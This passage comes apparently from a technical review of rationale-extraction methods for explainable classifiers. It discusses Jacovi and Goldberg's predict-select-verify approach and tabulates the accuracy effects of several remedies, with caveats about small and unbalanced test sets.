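Jacovi and Goldberg propose labeling the full text before selecting a highlight, which eliminates the channel. They call this method predict-select-verify because it ends by checking that the predictor gives the same label from the highlight alone.

Since the highlight only has to support the decision, it can still omit a control-flow input. In the chest-pain example, the predictor could use the troponin blood test while the highlight shows only the heart scan. A reader who knows this won't conclude that the blood test was irrelevant.

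The check is also easy to satisfy. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many different highlights may lead to the same label, so a further rule is needed to choose one that means something to people. For this they use contrastive explanations, which show why the predictor chose one label over a particular alternative.

### What the remedies cost in accuracy

Most of the remedies caused little loss of accuracy, and several improved it. The table gives the largest gain and the largest loss in the percentage of correct labels among the main experiments. It compares Liu and colleagues' correction with the standard model, and REAL-X with BASE-X, its jointly trained counterpart. Holvoet's figures come from the most accurate runs.

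| Remedy | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and correction | 81.8 → 87.3 (beer aroma) | 97.5 → 97.0 (hotel service) |
| REAL-X | 92.8 → 93.8 (digits) | 80.6 → 79.6 (artificial data) |
| Holvoet's penalty | 59 → 64 (MultiRC) | 84 → 80 (FEVER, 10% selected) |
| Shared encoder | 85.2 → 88.6 (beer aroma) | 97.5 → 93.5 (hotel location) |
| Complement predictor | 73.5 → 75.0 (relations between words) | 87.0 → 85.3 (beer appearance, label-aware selector) |

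Some of these differences are less reliable than they look. The hotel test sets contain only 200 reviews each, so a four-point loss is eight reviews. The beer test sets in Liu and colleagues' paper are very unbalanced. For aroma, 848 of the 877 reviews are positive, and a model that always answered "positive" would score 96.7%, well above every model in the comparison. Gains on these sets mainly show that a model recognises praise more often.

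Even if the remedy does not hurt a model's performance, the model may do worse than a classifier that receives the full input. On digits, REAL-X scored four points below a network that received every pixel. Jacovi and Goldberg compared several text models with full-text classifiers. The model of Lei and colleagues made 7% to 160% more errors, depending on the dataset, and FRESH, which trains its parts separately, made 0% to 90% more.

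Predict-select-verify avoids this loss because it predicts the label from the full text. Any drop in accuracy would have to come from the predictor's extra training on randomly highlighted texts.
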